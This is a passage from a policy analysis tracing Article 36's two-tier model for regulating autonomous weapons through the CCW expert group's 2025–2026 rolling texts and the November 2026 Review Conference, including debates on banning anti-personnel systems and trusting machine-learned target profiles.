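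By 2026 the wide approach had largely prevailed in the talks. Germany was among those supporting a treaty by 2024. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* defines the weapons much as Article 36 does, by their use of sensors and a generalised target profile. The GGE's chair recorded that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system can do. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function.

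The chair distinguished weapons that search for any member of a class from those that engage a "specific group of targets" that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. In practice, anti-tank munitions fired at a column that a commander has already located might therefore fall outside the GGE's characterisation, but Article 36 would include them if the munitions' own sensors determined which vehicles to strike. Türkiye accepted the characterisation only as a description that does not prejudge what states may agree later.

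### May a machine target people?

IHL generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers, and an artillery crew that shells a trench does not look at each person in it. Opponents of a ban can add that a machine might do better than the crew. In their 2019 working paper, American officials imagined a system that attacks enemy forces as they enter an area. They thought it "could be more discriminate than existing lawful means", such as a marked minefield or artillery fire. If it were, commanders might even have to use it as a precaution. The argument depends on how such a system would perform, and the officials offered no test results.

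The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued for "ethical autonomy" in unmanned systems since about 2009. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any strike that broke the rules of war. In *Targeting people*, written for Article 36, Brehm dismissed this as a prime example of an "imaginary techno-fix". She argued that legal concepts such as direct participation in hostilities require value judgements in a concrete situation, and that calculation cannot replace them. This does not fully answer Arkin, because software that cannot make such judgements could still kill fewer people unlawfully than frightened soldiers do. Supporters of a complete ban have to explain why fewer unlawful killings would not be enough.

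Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked what would follow if autonomous weapons were clearly better than humans at targeting and could save many lives (Heyns 2017). He concluded that the rights to life and dignity would still rule out full autonomy, and drew on the idea of a "dignified life" in the African human rights system. Under this view, some people might die who would have survived if autonomous weapons had been used. Moyes wrote that the ban should hold however militarily useful such weapons are. He concedes less than Heyns, because he does not address the civilians a precise weapon might save.

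Two other scholars, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons are already unlawful because attackers have a legal obligation to exercise discretion. If states accepted this argument, a ban would only confirm existing law. At least one major military power, the United States, does not accept it, since it reads the law as permitting a commander to decide in advance.

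The argument about surrendering and wounded soldiers is easier to test. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that recognising a surrender can depend on a person's tone of voice, facial expression or body language. The Group of 10, an informal group of mostly Latin American states, told the GGE that biometric markers would miss the cultural nuances of these signals.

The American comparison is a partial reply, since mines and shells do not spare the wounded either. But an armed force might also use such a weapon in place of soldiers with rifles, who can see raised hands and hold their fire. A government that believes its weapon would protect people could publish how often it fires on the unarmed, the wounded and the surrendering, and how soldiers perform in the same situations. These results would not affect Heyns's argument, because he assumes that the machine performs well. States would have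 to settle that question politically. The ICRC still asks for a ban on systems that target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

Armed forces have started to use software that suggests targets to a person, and the proposed ban would not cover such software. Minor cited Israel's use of AI tools in Gaza and the huge number of civilian casualties there. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls for additional rules. These would prevent AI-driven systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and any harm these cause.

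### Can anyone trust a machine-learned target profile?

Moyes objected that users may not know what else a machine-learned profile will match. Sauer cited a 2018 experiment by Anish Athalye and colleagues in which image-recognition software mistook a specially made turtle for a rifle. Tests on ordinary turtles would not have revealed this error, and an enemy could look for others like it.

The United States would rely on testing. In a 2019 paper, it said that whether a person may trust a machine's assessment depends on how rarely the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other intelligence supports the assessment, and how urgent the decision is. A very low rate of false positives, perhaps lower than a human's, would be a strong reason to trust the machine. The United States also pointed out that investigators could use system logs after a strike, and that developers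 could correct errors through software updates.

Even a system with a low error rate can be wrong in most of its matches if civilian vehicles greatly outnumber tanks. Suppose a system recognises 95% of tanks and wrongly matches only 1% of civilian vehicles. In an area with five tanks and twenty civilian vehicles, it will match an average of 4.75 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about 4% of its matches are wrong. With 500 civilian vehicles, it will match an average of five of them, and more than half of its matches are wrong. The commander therefore has to know what is in the area, as Article 36 insists. The error rate may also change in a place that looks different from the test site. The Americans acknowledged part of this problem when they warned that a weapon might cause unanticipated trouble if soldiers used it in ways its developers had not tested.

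Article 36 has since moved towards the case for testing. Its leaflet listed machine-learned profiles as prohibited, but its 2024 submission instead proposed a general rule that users must sufficiently understand their weapons. Under this rule, whether a machine-learned profile of an enemy tank complies would depend on how the particular software works and what its outputs mean for the weapon's operation. The American commentary of 2020 likewise said that the relevant personnel should "properly understand" these weapons.

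The United States and Article 36 still mean different things by understanding a weapon. For the United States, it may be enough to know how reliably the weapon performs, while Article 36 wants users to know which conditions will make it apply force. The difference matters after a mistake. According to the 2020 commentary, unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions does not in itself violate IHL. An armed force might call it a malfunction when a learned profile produces a wrong match, even if better tests would have revealed the risk.

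Weapons already in use provide little evidence either way. Minor reported in 2024 that aerial systems had appeared in Libya and Ukraine, and that their manufacturers claimed the systems used AI to detect and engage targets. She gave no error rates, and a manufacturer's claim does not establish how much the software did in a particular strike. The ICRC (2026) described autonomous weapons in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warned that armed forces were loosening these limits and bringing AI into their targeting. Sari also expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

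Most of this experience therefore comes from conditions in which a false match is least likely to kill a civilian. A good record against missiles at sea would show little about how a learned profile performs on a road full of lorries. To judge that, outsiders would need detailed results from tests in such places, including tests on objects the weapon is not supposed to hit. In 2024 Article 36 suggested that, once a treaty exists, states share good practice in evaluating these technologies. The United States was willing to share good practice on reviews within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. In 2026 Türkiye asked the GGE to record that nothing in its report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

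## From the leaflet to the two-tier proposals of 2021 to 2026

A two-tier treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 called this "the predominant orientation" in international discussions and said it had promoted such a structure. The leaflet appeared before most government proposals of this kind, but it was not the earliest plan. States that accept the two tiers still disagree about which weapons to prohibit.

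### The Campaign's treaty elements

In November 2019, eleven months before the leaflet, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published its own elements of a treaty, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic had prepared. Bonnie Docherty explained them in a February 2020 briefing, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. States would accept a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and weapons that select people as targets. For all other weapons that select and engage targets, they would take on positive obligations, such as making sure operators understand the weapon or limiting when and where it operates.

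This plan is very close to the leaflet's. Both cover every weapon that selects targets from sensor data and contain the same two prohibitions. Like Moyes, Docherty objected to machines that "reduce people to data points".

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, written with the Harvard clinic, came out on 20 October 2020, the day before Article 36 announced the leaflet. It gave a legal precedent for each part of the Campaign's plan. For example, the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers did not stop doctors from using lasers in eye surgery. Additional Protocol I has a similar structure to the plan, with a general duty followed by prohibitions and precautions. A diplomat defending a draft treaty would have found these precedents more useful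 than the leaflet's diagram.

The leaflet therefore cannot be the source of the Campaign's plan, but Article 36's earlier work may be. Docherty's briefing draws on that work directly when it quotes Article 36's reasons for preferring the word "meaningful". It also uses the term "target profiles", which is good evidence of a second borrowing because the term is unusual and Moyes had published *Target profiles* three months before the Campaign's elements appeared. The plan's structure is harder to attribute, since members of the same coalition could have worked it out together before any of them published it.

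The Campaign's proposal still differed from Article 36's model by including a general obligation, which would cover policing as well as war and close loopholes in the other rules. Docherty counted the ability to intervene after activation as a component of meaningful control, whereas Minor considered such safeguards secondary. Docherty also thought the final treaty was unlikely to restrict Phalanx or Iron Dome, while Article 36 used Phalanx as an example of a weapon whose users would have duties.

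### Where governments and the ICRC drew the line

Governments were already considering a combination of prohibitions and regulations when the GGE met in September 2020, a month before the leaflet was published. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) quotes Costa Rica's call at that session for a binding agreement containing both. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and at least 16 of those referred to "meaningful human control".

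The ICRC's position of May 2021 was the closest to the leaflet. It asked states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of use for the others. It also suggested restricting their use to situations without civilians, which Article 36 had not required.

France and Germany proposed a much narrower prohibition in 2021. They would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined them in a similar paper in 2022. Few armed forces would want a weapon outside their own chain of command, so this ban would do little to restrict them. A sentry gun that fires at people could remain legal if its owners supervised it.

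The French and German governments now used full autonomy to define only the weapons to be prohibited, rather than the whole subject of the talks. Moyes had suggested this in 2019, but the two governments could have arrived at it without reading him, as a way to keep their narrow ban while meeting other states' demands for wider rules.

The Belgian chair's 2021 drafts also combined prohibitions with regulations, but states did not adopt them. In May 2023 the GGE agreed on a weaker version. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, under this version states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, and they should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that function without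 human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He did not propose a separate ban on targeting people.

It is uncertain who first used the phrase "two-tier", and people now apply it to quite different treaties. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the research service of the German Bundestag, describes the CCW as pursuing a two-tier approach that bans weapons aimed directly at people. The paper relied on the ICRC and Human Rights Watch for this, but the ban was their demand and the GGE had not accepted it.

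### The elements of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on a "rolling text" under Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who revised it between sessions. The table compares the leaflet with the draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The group made several changes to this draft before adopting its final report on 4 September 2026.

| Subject | Leaflet, October 2020 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
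|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons that apply force based on sensor data, when no person has set the exact time and place | Systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention |
| Targeting people | Ban | No ban, but states should restrict use to "military objects" |
| Weapons that users cannot control | Ban, including on machine-learned target profiles | Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires |
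| Change during use | Ban on systems whose conditions for applying force can change | States should prevent significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention |
| Limits on operation | Duties to control location, duration and target specification | States should limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Standard of control | "Meaningful human control" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

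The two texts are most alike in their limits on operation. The GGE's draft also includes the number of engagements, a point Moyes had made in *Target profiles* but the leaflet had left out. However, the draft only recommends these limits, as examples of how states "should" ensure judgement and control, while Article 36's model would make them obligations.

The leaflet and the draft differ more in what they ban. The leaflet would prohibit certain designs regardless of where they were used. The draft also prohibits weapons that could never comply with IHL, but its rule on effects depends on the circumstances. An anti-ship weapon with a machine-learned target profile might comply with that rule in an empty sea and break it near a busy port. States that already accepted IHL could agree to the draft's bans without conceding much. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record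 that the report's "must" provisions reflect only existing obligations and bind each state only to the extent of its own.

Earlier drafts had come closer to the leaflet. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* found in that version both a duty to ensure human control and a prohibition linked to it. By December 2025 the GGE had dropped the separate prohibition. The text still described human judgement and control as "needed" to comply with the law, so whether a system was prohibited now depended on legality.

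Taken literally, the recommendation to restrict use to "military objects" would rule out weapons aimed at soldiers. But its stated purpose is to protect civilians, and elsewhere the draft forbids attacks on civilians without mentioning combatants. The 2024 draft had a tighter version, which Article 36 had recognised as an attempt to deal with anti-personnel weapons. It covered only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, and not objects such as bridges, which become military objectives only through their use or location. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) asked for the "by nature" restriction and an explicit ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly". It proposed both for a future treaty and, in the same working paper, urged states to keep the existing prohibitions.

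Docherty made a similar choice on 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). She wanted a ban on targeting people but said it could wait for negotiations, and urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. This was sensible if negotiations followed, but it meant that Article 36's allies were defending a text without the rule that Article 36 considered most morally urgent.

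Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions of the draft during the week. The group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the applicable law from international law as a whole to IHL. Removing the reference to ethics matters for Article 36's model because Moyes had based the ban on targeting people mainly on moral grounds. Human Rights Watch did not list the limits on target types, time and area among the cuts, so they probably stayed in the draft.

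The group also replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Docherty had wanted the word "human" to apply to both terms. Greece also preferred the earlier wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The final characterisation covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". The leaflet had also covered weapons whose force was not lethal. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari pointed out that the new wording might still be very broad. Earlier drafts had required "functionally integrated" components, which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile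 battery if the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" could include equipment that is not a weapon, in a network where different sensors and computers find the target from one strike to the next. States might then have to give that equipment a weapons review, and Sari doubted that they had clearly intended this.

### What Article 36 influenced

Article 36 had plenty of opportunity to influence the text. It circulated its comments on the 2024 draft before the GGE's session of March 2025. That September, Minor, speaking for Stop Killer Robots (2025), asked states to put prohibitions and positive obligations inside a broad category. At an online meeting in January 2026, the chair explained his latest changes to observers, including civil society groups (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

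It is much harder to find a change that Article 36 caused. In its comments on the 2024 draft, the organisation objected to the phrase "an integrated combination" because it could imply that all the functions had to be in one physical unit. The phrase does not appear in the adopted report. But the chair's explanation, which Sari quotes, was that delegations might understand the old terminology differently, and he said the new words had the same meaning.

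Article 36 had also complained that the draft did not require users to understand their weapons. The December 2025 version recommends testing and training so that people understand what a weapon can do and what effects to expect. But Docherty had suggested a similar requirement in February 2020, and the United States had called for proper understanding later that year. It is unclear whether any of the three persuaded the states.

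An even more obvious source for the two-tier structure is the CCW's full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Diplomats had worked under that title for decades and could have thought of banning some weapons and restricting others without the leaflet.

Article 36's best-documented influence is on vocabulary, although the GGE did not put "meaningful human control" in its elements. The Campaign and later the ICRC took up the term "target profile", so Article 36's analysis is a likely source for both. For the rest of the model, one can say only that Article 36 helped argue for an approach that others were also developing.

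### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still wanted to use the text for negotiations, and warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. Both statements appear in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

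By then, a majority of the convention's members supported a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations based on the elements, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 members. The 76 states had endorsed the versions under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the final session, not the weaker text that the GGE adopted.

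The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a new set of rules. Magnus Løvold (2026) describes what happened to the proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on reports from closed meetings.

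By his account, a clear majority backed the protocol early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, the usual mark of disagreement. Friday's version was called a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

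The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. They also left its structure open, although "prohibitions and restrictions" nearly repeats the convention's title. The 2021 Review Conference had mentioned only "possible measures", so the main advance in five years was that the states now aimed to produce an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding agreement that year.

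Article 36 had expected this kind of obstruction, which is why in 2019 it put its hopes in a sufficient group of states. In 2024 it asked for a process open to all states that no single country could block. The Review Conference supports its view of the CCW, since seventy members could not get even a mandate to negotiate, and the majority gave up one term after another, hoping to keep the support of Russia and the United States.

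It is less certain that the sufficient group exists. Brazil's joint statement at the GGE's last session, which 47 countries supported, called for negotiations "within the CCW". A government may have signed it because the major military powers would take part. Britain told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject. The count of 76 therefore does not measure how many states would join talks outside the CCW. Automated Decision Research also lists 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general, but not all of them have endorsed the GGE's elements.

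States that negotiated outside the CCW could restore what the GGE cut and add the ban on targeting people. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and the treaty could then affect them only through the stigma that Article 36 expects clear prohibitions to create. On 3 December 2026, twelve days after the conference ended, ICRC Humanitarian Law and Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to return to a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
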